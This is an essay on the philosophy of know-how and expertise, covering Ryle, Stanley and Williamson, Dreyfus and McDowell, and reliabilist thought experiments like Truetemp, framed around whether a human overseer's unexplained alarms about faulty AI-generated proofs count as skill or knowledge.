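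Some historians of philosophy think Stanley has misread Ryle. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, shows that G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, both serious philosophers, held positions very like the one Stanley calls absurd. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, raises a more damaging objection. Ryle wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent, and Small argues that Stanley's "guidance" leaves this unexplained. Someone who knows several ways to open a door may sensibly choose to turn the knob, then twist it so hard that it comes off. Her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door explains neither the sensible choice nor the clumsy twist. Stanley leaves the application of knowledge to automatic mechanisms, but Small says we then cannot credit the guidance to the person.

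Stanley can reply that Ryle's own account may face the same regress, because if using a fact takes knowing-how, using knowing-how may take more knowing-how. On balance, the regress argument refutes the idea that the referee must consult a rule. It does not refute the milder intellectualism, though that view still lacks an explanation of intelligence. Both sides can therefore accept that an overseer may consult no rules and be unable to recite any.

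### Skill and habit

Ryle thought that intelligent people apply standards as well as meeting them. They are ready to correct their slips, improve on their successes and learn from other people's examples. He did not think reliable performance was enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle notes that nobody calls them intelligent. Nor would anyone call a parrot logical for squawking "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises.

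The difference comes partly from how people learn. An army can drill a recruit to march and slope arms until he does both without thinking. But learning to shoot and read maps requires training, in which he learns what counts as a mistake and how to avoid it, so he can judge his own performance.

Small finds four marks of skill in Ryle's writing:

- Skilled people pay heed to what they are doing, without having to watch themselves do it.
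- They can cope with circumstances that vary, whereas a habit repeats itself.
- They acquired the skill through training, which develops judgment, and not through drill alone.
- They use the same skill in many activities, including criticising, teaching, imagining and predicting.

Ryle says that a person who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie the knot, but also to correct a pupil's clumsy attempt or to work out from a bad knot which movement went wrong.

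The line between skill and habit is less clear than Ryle suggests. He admits that skills contain habits, and Small objects that Ryle treats a soldier's rifle drill and a smoker's craving as the same sort of thing. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, also warn against treating the marks of skill as strict requirements. A clown with a natural gift for tripping over may never have needed a lesson, but they still count his tripping as a skill because it makes sense to ask who taught him, even if the answer is "nobody". Likewise, an overseer with a natural ability to spot bad arguments would not fail Ryle's test merely because the ability was untaught.

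### The argument from grammar

Stanley and Williamson also give a positive argument for intellectualism, based on the way people talk. The referee may know where to find a newspaper, what to do in an emergency and how to tell a bad proof. In each case "know" comes before an indirect question. On the standard account in linguistics, someone knows where to find a newspaper if they know a fact that answers the question of where to find one. Stanley and Williamson treat "how" the same way.

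That leaves the question of which fact the referee has to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, "how to tell a bad proof" is ambiguous in two respects. It can mean how someone should tell or how they could tell, and it can be about people in general or about the referee herself. The relevant question here is how she herself could tell. One answer is enough, just as a cook who has only one recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. The result is a definition:

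*A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way, w, such that the person knows that w is a way for them to do it.*

As it stands, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true. The beginner now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim, but still cannot swim.

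Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle only if she also thinks of the relevant fact "under a practical mode of presentation" (quoted in Bzdak 2008, *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*). A mode of presentation is a way of having a fact in mind. For example, John might see that a certain man's trousers are on fire without realising that the man is himself. He knows the fact, but not in the first-person way that would make him react. On this account, the beginner and the swimmer have the same fact about swimming in mind, but only the swimmer has it in mind in the practical way.

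Noë thinks the comparison fails. There is independent reason to say that John's two thoughts concern the same fact, since there is only one man and one pair of trousers, but no such reason to say that the swimmer and the beginner know the same fact. Stanley and Williamson need practical modes of presentation to make that claim plausible, so they cannot use the claim as evidence that such modes exist. Noë adds that the new theory keeps Ryle's distinction in a different place, because knowing a fact practically is still very different from knowing it in any other way.

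Noë also doubts that grammar is good evidence about minds. His dog Pip knows how to catch a Frisbee. If knowing how is knowledge of a fact, then Pip grasps a fact about ways of catching Frisbees, yet scientists still debate whether dogs can grasp facts. Stanley and Williamson answer that people also say things like "Pip knows that he will get a treat". Noë replies that what people say may not be true.

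Other languages complicate the argument further. French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, for this kind of knowledge, and it never takes an indirect question or a "that" clause. Intellectualists can answer that if a Russian sentence means the same as an English one, the same facts make both true, whatever their grammar.

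Some of Noë's fellow critics find practical modes of presentation too obscure to help. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that they cannot solve the problem of the beginner who knows the fact but still sinks. Carlotta Pavese makes the idea more concrete by comparing these modes to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a machine can carry out, and someone who thinks of a task practically breaks it down into parts that they can carry out. This account is clearer, but it brings intellectualism close to Ryle's view, because anyone who thinks of a task this way must be able to perform it.

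### Knowing how and being able

Knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it, since there are cases of each without the other. If they were the same, the overseer's record of spotting bad reasoning would be enough to show whether the overseer knows how to spot it. Philosophers often attribute the view that they are the same to Ryle, although Small denies that Ryle held it.

Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who loses her arms. They say she still knows how to play, but can't. Noë replies that someone may be unable to play because she lacks the ability, or because she has it but lacks something she needs to use it, such as a piano. At first, losing her arms is like losing her piano, but as the years go by it becomes less plausible that she has kept the ability. Noë treats Stanley and Williamson's other example, a ski instructor who cannot do the jumps she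 teaches, similarly. An instructor who used to do the jumps is like the pianist, while one who never could knows how people do them but does not know how to do them herself.

If an AI system stopped writing out its reasoning, its overseer would be like a pianist without a piano. They might keep their know-how for years, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

Being able to do something also seems insufficient for knowing how to do it. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives David Carr's example of a novice trampolinist who lands a difficult somersault by luck. A long record of success rules out that kind of luck, but not the problem in an example from Katherine Hawley. Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he is annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette packet, which she does, without noticing, whenever she smokes.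 Susie succeeds every time she tries, but she does not seem to know how to annoy Joe.

An overseer could be in Susie's position, believing they were following the logic of each proof when they were really reacting to a quirk of layout that happened to accompany errors. The case is less clear if the overseer has no theory about why a proof feels wrong to them. They intend to pick out faulty proofs, and they succeed by relying on that feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a person who does something intentionally knows how to do it. By that principle, this overseer probably knows how to spot a bad proof, even though they cannot say why their method works.

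### What the referee knows

Suppose the referee is as inarticulate as the overseer. She returns a manuscript with the words "It's wrong" and has nothing to add.

According to intellectualists, she knows a fact of the form "this is a way for me to tell a bad proof", where "this" refers to whatever she does as she reads. She may be able to convey this fact only by showing what she does. She could also put a version of it into words: "Reading slowly and noticing whether I feel uneasy is a way for me to tell a bad proof." Even if true, that would not help a mathematician repair the proof, because it is a fact about how she reads proofs. Understanding why the proof fails requires knowing a fact about the proof itself, such as that line 14 divides by zero, and Stanley and Williamson's theory does not imply that she knows one.

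On Ryle's view, a skilled reader's knowledge is in how she reads. She slows down where the argument moves quickly, drops a suspicion after a second look, and adjusts when the proof comes from an unfamiliar field. Ryle would not expect her to explain this well. He writes that experts in disciplines such as mathematics "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. Advising others also requires at least the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress.

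Ryle does require that when someone knows how to do a thing, it must be possible in principle to state why they tend to succeed. An inarticulate expert can meet this condition, because someone else may state the reasons. Aristotle worked out principles that other people had been reasoning by, and Izaak Walton did the same for anglers. A researcher who studied the referee's verdicts might do it for her. If nobody could ever find a method in those verdicts, Ryle would have trouble calling them skilled.

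So settling the philosophical dispute doesn't help an editor who needs to know what is wrong with the manuscript. Both sides can credit the referee with knowledge, but neither supplies reasons she could give the editor. Neither side rules out that an outsider might discover her method. Noë credits her with the most, since he calls practical abilities a type of understanding. A surfer sees signs on a calm horizon that other people miss, and knows from them where to paddle. The referee evidently picks up something in a proof that others miss, but she can't tell the editor which page to look at.

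### Testing for skill

Ryle's contrast between skill and habit is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an overseer, because it suggests things to check besides the score.

Self-correction is the easiest to measure. The overseer could reread 1,000 proofs a week after first judging them, before learning which verdicts were correct, and change any verdict. If they changed 60 verdicts and 45 of the changes were from wrong to right, they would be catching their own lapses. If only 30 were, the second reading would not have improved their overall accuracy.

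A tester could also look at what the overseer learns from mistakes. Suppose the overseer wrongly flags 40 out of 100 sound proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity. After the tester points out these errors, the overseer flags only 10 out of 100 sound ones in the next batch and still catches as many faulty ones as before. This is better than just flagging fewer proofs by contradiction, which would let more faulty ones through. The improvement is not conclusive evidence of skill, since rewards and corrections can improve a seal's performance too. The evidence would be stronger if the overseer also improved on a related kind of proof without having received feedback on it.

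The clove-hitch example suggests looking for the same skill in other activities. Ryle describes a boy who can no longer state the rules of chess but can still teach a beginner by making correct moves and undoing the beginner's wrong ones. Similarly, an overseer who cannot explain their judgments might still be able to tell which of two attempted repairs is better, spot another overseer's false alarms, or train an apprentice just by giving verdicts. If they can only raise alarms, their ability looks more like a habit than a skill.

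Paying heed is the most awkward mark of intelligent action to test. Ryle thinks people acting intelligently would do worse if they stopped thinking about what they were doing, so a skilled overseer's accuracy should drop if they had to count musical tones while reading. An employer might well prefer an overseer whose accuracy did not drop. That is reasonable while the kinds of cases stay the same, when habit may be all the job needs. Relying on habit becomes dangerous when the AI system changes, because someone acting from habit isn't watching for signs that the habit has stopped working.

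The result could also affect who has to answer for a missed error. Ryle refuses to call the clock and the seal intelligent and reserves that title for "the persons responsible for their performances". By the same reasoning, if an overseer's alarms turned out to be a drilled response, whoever designed the drill would have to answer first for a failure.

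## Whether absorbed expert judgment can be assessed for its reasons

Ryle expected skilled people to pay heed to what they are doing, but Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher known for attacking early artificial intelligence research, thought that experts at their best do not. If he was right, an overseer who says "I have no reason, it just looks wrong" may be reporting completely and accurately, and a colleague who keeps asking for the reason is looking for one that doesn't exist.

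### From rules to intuition

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, set out a five-stage model of skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, summarises the stages. For a mathematician learning to check proofs, they might go like this:

1. A novice follows rules regardless of context, such as "look for divisions by zero".
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that only experience teaches, such as the look of a rushed argument.
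3. A competent checker makes a plan, perhaps to test the riskiest step first, and follows it deliberately.
4. A proficient checker sees at once which part matters but still has to work out what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what matters and responds, without working anything out.

Psychologists have recorded chess masters searching through possible moves since Adriaan de Groot's studies in the 1940s, and critics often cite this against the Dreyfus brothers' model of expertise. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, reply that the brothers only described experts "when things are proceeding normally". They say that a master who senses an opportunity does calculate, but then judges the resulting positions by intuition.

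Hubert Dreyfus concluded that experts generally cannot give the reasons for what they do. In a passage quoted by Gobet, he says that a master may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning behind an intuitive move "because there is none". The master constructs any explanation afterward, and it might defend the move very well without describing where the move came from. Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in *Chess and Psychology*, agrees that a brilliant move can look logical after the game although no such logic produced it.

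The Dreyfus brothers called expert action "arational". According to Gobet's *Reply to Dreyfus & Rousse* (2018), they defined this as action "without conscious analytic decomposition and recombination". This describes how someone arrived at an action, but it doesn't imply that they had no reason for it. A driver who brakes for a child in the road doesn't stop to analyse the situation, but the child is surely her reason for braking.

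### What McDowell means by "conceptual"

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that perception already involves concepts, before people make any judgment. Dreyfus attacked this idea in a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association, calling it the "Myth of the Mental". Gehrman and Schwenkler explain in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* that Dreyfus thought skilled people respond directly to their surroundings, without mentally representing the relevant features or the goal that makes them relevant.

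Dreyfus took McDowell to mean that using a concept involves standing back from a situation and applying something general to it. McDowell rejected this reading in *What Myth?* (2007). Cheng (2015), in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, quotes his explanation that conceptual capacities are those that "belong to their subject's rationality". In *Mind and World*, McDowell had called his sense of "conceptual" demanding because the person must be able to use the same capacities in active thinking, where they can question the grounds for what they think. This requirement concerns what the person could do with an experience. They need not be thinking or putting anything into words at the time.

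For example, someone who sees an unnamed shade of green in a shop can remember it, decide that *that* shade would suit the kitchen, and wonder whether the lighting misled them. The experience is therefore conceptual in McDowell's sense, even if they were thinking about something else at the time. Likewise, the driver braked without deliberating, but she can answer "that child" when her passenger asks why. McDowell would say that she braked for that reason and didn't just think of it afterwards.

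Dreyfus apologised in print for the misreading and then changed his objection. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), he says the real issue is whether a subject is present when somebody is fully absorbed. Borrowing from Martin Heidegger, he says a carpenter notices a hammer *as* too heavy when it causes trouble, but while the work goes well there is no place even for a concept that merely points the hammer out. He accuses McDowell of inferring from people's occasional exercise of a capacity that it is always operating. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote Sean Kelly's comparison with a child who believes the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever he looks.

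The refrigerator-light comparison works well against anyone who thinks that experts are always consciously considering their reasons. It works less well against McDowell, who can say that reflection reveals reasons that were already there, just as the light reveals food that was there in the dark. Dreyfus needs the stronger claim that reflection transforms absorbed experience. He did believe this, but he gives little evidence that it transforms the experience so much that every answer experts later give about their reasons is unreliable.

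The two men restated their positions in *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* (2013), edited by Joseph Schear. McDowell accused Dreyfus of a myth of his own, that the mind is always detached from what the body is doing. Zahavi's *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority* (2012), in the same volume, points out that Dreyfus accepts an idea of the mind much like McDowell's, rather than offering a rival one, and denies that it applies to absorbed action. Zahavi also asks how Dreyfus can describe what absorption is like if, as Dreyfus sometimes suggests, it involves no experience. Dreyfus had compared the absorbed person to a pilot whose radio beacon stays silent until the plane strays off course. If nothing registers until then, people's memories of being "in the zone" are not good evidence of what guided them.

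McDowell has a different difficulty, because the reasons he can credit to experts may be too coarse to be useful. One of his examples is Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees infielder, who could have said that he threw to first base to get a runner out. This would be true, but it would not explain why he released the ball at that moment. An overseer who says "I flagged it because it seemed unsound" gives the same kind of reason, and their manager learns nothing from it.

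### Chess at one minute a side

Dreyfus's favourite example was blitz chess, especially its fastest forms. If each player has one minute for the whole game, a 40-move game leaves a second and a half per move. *Troubles with anti-intellectualism* reports Dreyfus's argument that this is too little time to analyse the position. He had also heard a grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes made a move before he could take in the board.

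Suppose a chess player captures a knight in under a second and explains after the game that it was guarding a square she wanted for her queen. McDowell can accept that she did not deliberate but still say she saw that the knight was guarding the square and took it for that reason. Dreyfus would say that she is now looking at the position as a merely competent player would, and has found a respectable reason for a move she made without one. The speed of the move does not show which account is right, because both allow for a fast move and a later explanation.

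Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, rejects an assumption the two men share. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018), she argues that players deliberate consciously even in one-minute games, drawing partly on two small studies of her own. Oxford University Press's *How fast can you think?* (2016) describes an experiment in which four strong players thought aloud during such games. They expected talking to slow them down too much, but once the clocks started they talked almost without stopping, mostly in fragments about what the opponent might do next. They beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones, and felt they had played at least as well as usual.

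The experiment had only four players, and Montero herself raises the possibility that speaking made their thoughts conscious. A reader commented that the players might have been justifying their moves to an audience rather than reporting what was in their minds. The experiment undermines the claim that there is no time to think, but it does not establish that players normally think this way when silent, or that the thoughts they voiced determined their moves.

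Evidence from chess played with less time per move gives some support to both sides. Dreyfus and Rousse note that strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds per move. But when Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, with less time for each move, his performance fell from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646. Gobet and Herbert Simon called the drop slight, but other researchers calculated that it would have dropped the world's best player to about 60th place. It may be that grandmasters owe most of their strength to intuition and that deliberation decides the games between them.

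### Montero and Evans on intuition

Dreyfus could accept all this and still maintain that the intuition underlying the calculation has no reasons. Montero and Cory Evans, a chess master, challenged that claim in 2011. According to Gobet, they argue that experts consciously know and use many rules of thumb. Some are basic, like "control the centre", and others are very specific, such as where to put a rook in a particular variation of an opening.

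Montero and Evans give the example of a player who instantly sees that a sacrifice will lead to checkmate. The player recognises a standard attack in the Dragon Sicilian opening and knows that in such positions a sacrifice on the column at the edge of the board leads to mate. The insight feels immediate, but the player can state the kind of position and what the sacrifice leads to, which together are a good reason for the move. Montero and Evans conclude that even the intuitive part of chess is rational. They see no reason to think that players are "radically mistaken" about their own thoughts.

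Dreyfus could reply that this explanation mentions the kind of position but not how the player recognised it, or how the player knew that this position was not an exception. Montero and Evans themselves say that games between grandmasters are decided at moments when somebody breaks a specific rule of thumb, and a player cannot learn from the rule when to break it. They can answer that the player works this out by conscious calculation, but calculation has to stop at some position that the player simply judges to be good or bad.

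A player's quick overall evaluation of a position is the closest thing in chess to an overseer's alarm. *Intuition in chess* reports an experiment in which 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class professionals, evaluated positions they saw only briefly. Stronger players gave better evaluations, and differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Quick evaluations can therefore reflect expertise, but the result does not show whether the players had reasons for them.

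Players are also not always right about their own thinking. Gobet describes a study in which chess experts found a familiar solution to a problem and then had to find a better one. They said they were looking for it, but recordings showed their eyes returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the familiar solution. This should make Montero and Evans less confident about self-reports, and psychologists have also found that people sometimes invent reasons for their choices. But a player can be wrong about where they are looking and still have had a reason for a move.

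Gobet's own position, which he also defends in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, lies between the two. He thinks experts decide in one way and justify their decisions in another. Like Kahneman and Klein, he treats intuition as recognition. A pattern triggers a move, as in "given an open line, put a rook on it". Some of these rules were never conscious, so a player can respond to something definite without being able to name it.

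### What a colleague can ask about an alarm

Suppose an overseer flags a proof in which line 14 divides by zero. If McDowell is right, a colleague can sensibly ask what in the proof the overseer was responding to, even if the only answer is "that step". The colleague can then check the step and judge whether the answer is good. This makes the overseer answerable to some extent, meaning that others can fairly demand the overseer's reasons.

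If Dreyfus is right, there may be no such answer, and the colleague can assess only the record of past alarms. That record could include tests in which somebody changed one step to see whether the alarm stopped. The colleague would learn from those tests what causes the alarm, as a householder might learn that steam sets off the smoke detector, but not a reason on which the overseer had acted.

The difference matters most when an alarm is correct for a bad reason. An overseer of an AI lending system might raise alarms that usually turn out to be right, but do so in reaction to foreign surnames that happen to be common in a badly entered batch of files. On McDowell's view, colleagues can criticise the overseer for treating a surname as a reason. O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, objects that Dreyfus leaves no basis for such criticism. If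 nobody can reconstruct an absorbed action, nobody can ask whether the person acted for the wrong reasons. The bank could then still detect the pattern and remove the overseer, but this would be like replacing a faulty instrument rather than correcting a person's judgment.

Dreyfus says that his absorbed coping is his own, and his responsibility, because he can break it off. Gehrman and Schwenkler add that people can tell what somebody is absorbed in. They contrast a driver who is attending to the road with the same driver grinding the gears while arguing with a spouse by voice text. A supervisor could likewise notice that an overseer's mind was elsewhere and have good reason to discount the alarm. But an attentive overseer may still be reacting to something irrelevant, such as surnames.

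Dreyfus's account of alarms also makes the inarticulate overseer harder to explain. He writes that an absorbed person must be able to start monitoring if the brain "sends an alarm signal that something is going wrong". The person then becomes attentive, like the carpenter who notices that the hammer is too heavy. On this account, an overseer who feels an alarm should stop being absorbed and begin to notice something, perhaps that one step looks too quick. What they notice might not be what set off the alarm, but it would be strange for them to look again and find nothing.

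One possible explanation is that the overseer in the pure case never went through the Dreyfus brothers' earlier stages. A chess master who stops to think can fall back on rules learned as a novice, but an overseer who learned only from scored verdicts on superhuman problems has none. This is a problem for McDowell too. Ward's *Transformative Embodied Cognition* defends a view close to McDowell's, on which reason changes human skills themselves rather than being added on top of them. That is plausible for a mathematician whose unease about line 14 comes from years of learning why nobody may divide by zero, but less so for somebody who learned only that certain proofs get a red light.

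### The overseer who can point but not explain

Some overseers might fall between these cases. They raise an alarm and point to line 14, but cannot say what is wrong with it. Schear argues that giving reasons requires objects that a person can think about and identify again, and that Dreyfus's absorbed expert has none. An overseer who points to line 14 does have one, because the overseer can find the line again and other people can look at it. A follower of Dreyfus might say that the overseer pointed automatically, as the grandmaster moves a piece. Even so, the pointing would give colleagues something more specific to check than the verdict.

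Suppose this overseer reads 100 faulty proofs of 40 lines each and flags 80 of them. In 50 of the 80, the overseer points to the line that a proof checker rejects, whereas pointing at random would find about two. The other 30 also count as successes in the record of alarms, even though the overseer pointed to the wrong line. Some of these may be near misses, since a mistake in line 14 can make line 20 look absurd. The rest may be the cases O'Connor worries about, in which a correct verdict rests on bad reasons, and nobody could identify them from the verdicts alone.

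An overseer who only points to a line doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Two overseers might both choose line 14, one because it divides by zero and the other because it is the longest line on the page. If always picking the longest line would have been right in 45 of the 80 cases, the overseer's 50 correct choices are much less impressive.

Some faults also have no single location. A proof might use a word in one sense in line 3 and another in line 30, with nothing wrong in either line alone. An overseer who could point to only one line would seem to have missed the fault, but one who pointed to both would have indicated that they do not fit together, and a colleague could probably work out the explanation from there.

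## Thought experiments about reliable but unexplained belief, and surveys of how people judge them

An overseer may judge correctly nearly every time whether a proof is faulty, yet be unable to explain an alarm or point to a faulty line. Many people would say that this overseer knows which proofs are faulty, while others would say that the overseer only has accurate hunches. Philosophers have argued about the difference since the 1970s, often using invented characters who are always right about something without knowing how.

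### Thermometers and reliable processes

A good thermometer reads 20 degrees when the air is at 20 degrees, because laws of nature connect the reading to the temperature. In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong used this as a model for beliefs that people don't infer from anything else, such as the belief that it is raining when they look outside. *Externalism and the Truth Connection* (Mattey, 2002) explains that, for Armstrong, such a belief is knowledge if a law-like connection guarantees that it is true whenever the person holds it. The person doesn't need to know anything about the connection. This standard is so strict that an overseer who ever raises a false alarm would seem to fail it.

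Alvin Goldman's reliabilism is less demanding. On this view, a true belief is knowledge when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell that it does. In 1979 Goldman gave a similar account of justified beliefs, which can be false. Sight, memory and good reasoning usually produce justified beliefs, unlike wishful thinking. Goldman's list of faulty processes, quoted in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), includes "mere hunchwork". But hunches are on the list only because they usually turn out wrong, so an overseer's hunches could be justified beliefs if they usually turn out right.

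Goldman did not say exactly how reliable a process must be to justify the beliefs it produces, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above 50%. For an overseer, the relevant figure is the share of alarms that are correct, which falls as the AI system makes fewer mistakes. The same overseer's alarms might be right 64% of the time on an error-prone system and 1.6% of the time on a much better one. If the overseer believed every alarm, those beliefs might barely count as justified under reliabilism on the worse system but could not on the better one, so engineers could remove the overseer's justification just by improving the system.

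### Norman, Amanda and Mr Truetemp

Reliabilism's main critics are internalists, who hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it. One of them, Laurence BonJour, invented a series of clairvoyants, whose stories are retold in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013). Each clairvoyant correctly believes, through a reliable power, that the President is in New York. Samantha believes it despite evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has tested his power many times and failed to confirm it. Maud's friends have given her a great deal of evidence that nobody has such a power.

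A reliabilist can handle these three cases by adding that the believer must have no good reason to doubt the belief or its source. Norman's case is harder, because he has no evidence for or against his power, or about where the President is. BonJour argues that Norman is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" to keep his belief about the President, whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does believe it, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch.

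BonJour later told a similar story about Amanda, who accepts her clairvoyant beliefs and has never checked any of them. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes his complaint that, as far as Amanda can tell, such a belief is no better than "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction".

In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device called a tempucomp in the head of a man named Mr Truetemp. A pinhead-sized sensor on his scalp measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks these thoughts against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, accepts the thought without reflecting, and is right. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows that it is 104 degrees and answers, "Surely not."

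BonJour also imagines that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. He says it would be more rational for Norman to bet on this belief than on his clairvoyant one, even though the clairvoyance never errs. By the same reasoning, an overseer who could halt only one of two bridge projects should halt the one where a test beam had cracked, not the one they have an unexplained bad feeling about. That seems right if nobody has ever checked these feelings, but wrong if they have predicted a hundred collapses.

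Robert Fogelin replied to BonJour with a more ordinary example. Most people can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart. They have no idea how they do it, and those who think there are only five senses hold a view that rules out this ability, yet nobody calls them irresponsible for trusting it. Fogelin is right that people need not know how a source of belief works before they trust it. But unlike Norman, these people have a long record of success, even if they have never thought of it as one, because they have looked down at their legs thousands of times and found them where they expected.

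### What might be wrong with the cases

Goldman shares the feeling that Truetemp and Amanda lack knowledge, but he doesn't trust it. He suggests that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, based on how reliable those ways are, and judge new cases by their resemblance to items on the lists. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's bad list, so they reject Norman's belief even after reading that his power never fails.

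This explanation works less well for Truetemp because, as Nagel points out, tempucomps aren't on anyone's list. We might expect people to have no opinion about a case that resembles nothing familiar, rather than to say no. If Goldman is right, though, people's opinions of an inarticulate overseer could depend heavily on how the overseer is described. They could judge two overseers with identical scores differently if one is said to have "an expert's eye", which suggests something on the good list, and the other "funny feelings about proofs", which suggests something on the bad one.

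In 1986 Goldman also argued that Norman does have evidence against his power. A clairvoyant adult would by now have noticed that he formed beliefs he could not explain and that they turned out to be true. Norman has noticed no such thing, so he should conclude that he is not clairvoyant. Beddor finds this argument attractive and tests it with Baby Norman, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young for a lack of confirmation to be evidence against his power. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, though some readers may still feel that something is wrong with it. In *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016), Ghijsen also looks for a reason Norman and Truetemp have to doubt the source of their beliefs, and ties it to the mind's mechanisms for monitoring itself.

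Jack Lyons thinks the problem is where the powers came from. On his view, a belief that isn't inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a mixture of learning and inborn constraints. An implant does not qualify, but a feel for proofs built up from thousands of scored examples might. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. His counterexample is Noramoon, who belongs to a clairvoyant species but was born without the power and accidentally gained it from radioactive waste an hour later. He thinks her beliefs are as justified as her cousin's. On either view, a trained overseer's beliefs seem better justified than Truetemp's.

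Nagel's own reply is that Truetemp's beliefs, as most readers picture them, are not reliably formed. She separates two stages that Lehrer's story runs together. The device gives Truetemp a thought about the temperature, and then he accepts it. People normally accept a surprising thought only after weighing the relevant information they are conscious of, and this is reliable only if they have suitable information to weigh. Truetemp has none, and would have accepted the thought just as readily if the device had read five degrees too high. His beliefs are true because the device happens to be accurate, even though he forms them in a bad way.

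An internalist could add a failsafe to the case that shuts down the device whenever it becomes inaccurate. Nagel answers that this would be arbitrary, because acceptance as people know it works on what is conscious, and the failsafe does not. This reply is less convincing than the rest of her argument. It shows that readers would find the revised case hard to imagine, but the process could still be reliable.

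She also considers a reading on which Truetemp never goes through a stage of accepting the belief, which just arrives, as when someone recognises a friend's face. She thinks he is not irresponsible on this reading, since nobody can be irresponsible about something they cannot control. There is nothing wrong with having a hunch, even if it would be wrong to endorse it on reflection.

This matters for how an employer writes an overseer's instructions. An overseer told to press the button when the uneasy feeling comes only has to report the hunch. If the instruction is instead to press it on concluding that the proof is faulty, the overseer has to endorse the hunch without any reasons, which is what BonJour objects to.

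Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge offers a way for both sides to be right. As Mattey describes it, animal knowledge comes from responding well to one's surroundings, while reflective knowledge also requires a view of how one's belief connects to the truth. Small children and dogs have plenty of animal knowledge. On this account, Truetemp might have animal knowledge of the temperature but no reflective knowledge. Mattey thinks arguing over which of the two is really "knowledge" is sterile.

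Sosa also holds that knowledge is belief that is correct because of the believer's competence. This makes it doubtful that Truetemp has even animal knowledge, since John Greco can attribute the reliability to the tempucomp rather than to Truetemp. An overseer who developed a feel for proofs through practice has a better claim to knowledge, because the competence is the overseer's own. But Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge does not settle which kind an organisation should want from someone who can stop the system.

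### Asking people who are not philosophers

Lehrer expected his readers to agree with his "Surely not." In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported a survey of 228 undergraduates, eight of whom they excluded. The students read about a man named Charles. A falling rock has "rewired" his brain so that he is always right about the temperature, but he is unaware of the change. The students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Charles knows it is 71 degrees in his room.

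Some students first read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor has learned from a leading journal that two floor cleaners make a poisonous gas. They then gave Charles an average of 2.4. Others first read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" before some coin flips but is right only about half the time, so he clearly doesn't know how the coin will land. They gave Charles an average of 3.2. The researchers concluded that answers this unstable could not count as evidence against reliabilism. They added that Lehrer had introduced Truetemp straight after discussing clear cases of knowledge, which might have made his readers more likely to answer "no". In 2010 Jennifer Wright reported similar shifts when people answered yes or no.

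Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports three experiments, one in Polish and two in English, that found no effect of the preceding story, though it does not treat them as decisive. Three larger experiments, published in the journal Synthese in 2023, recruited English speakers online and excluded anyone with a philosophy degree.

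| Survey | Measure | Charles's story alone or first | After a clear case of knowledge | After a clear case of non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008 | Mean agreement, 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2023, 1,626 people | Mean agreement, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright, 2010, first experiment | Said he knows | Not reported | 40% | 55% |
| 2023, 740 people | Said he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
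| Wright, 2010, second experiment | Said he knows | Not reported | 57% | 84% |
| 2023, 555 people | Said he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

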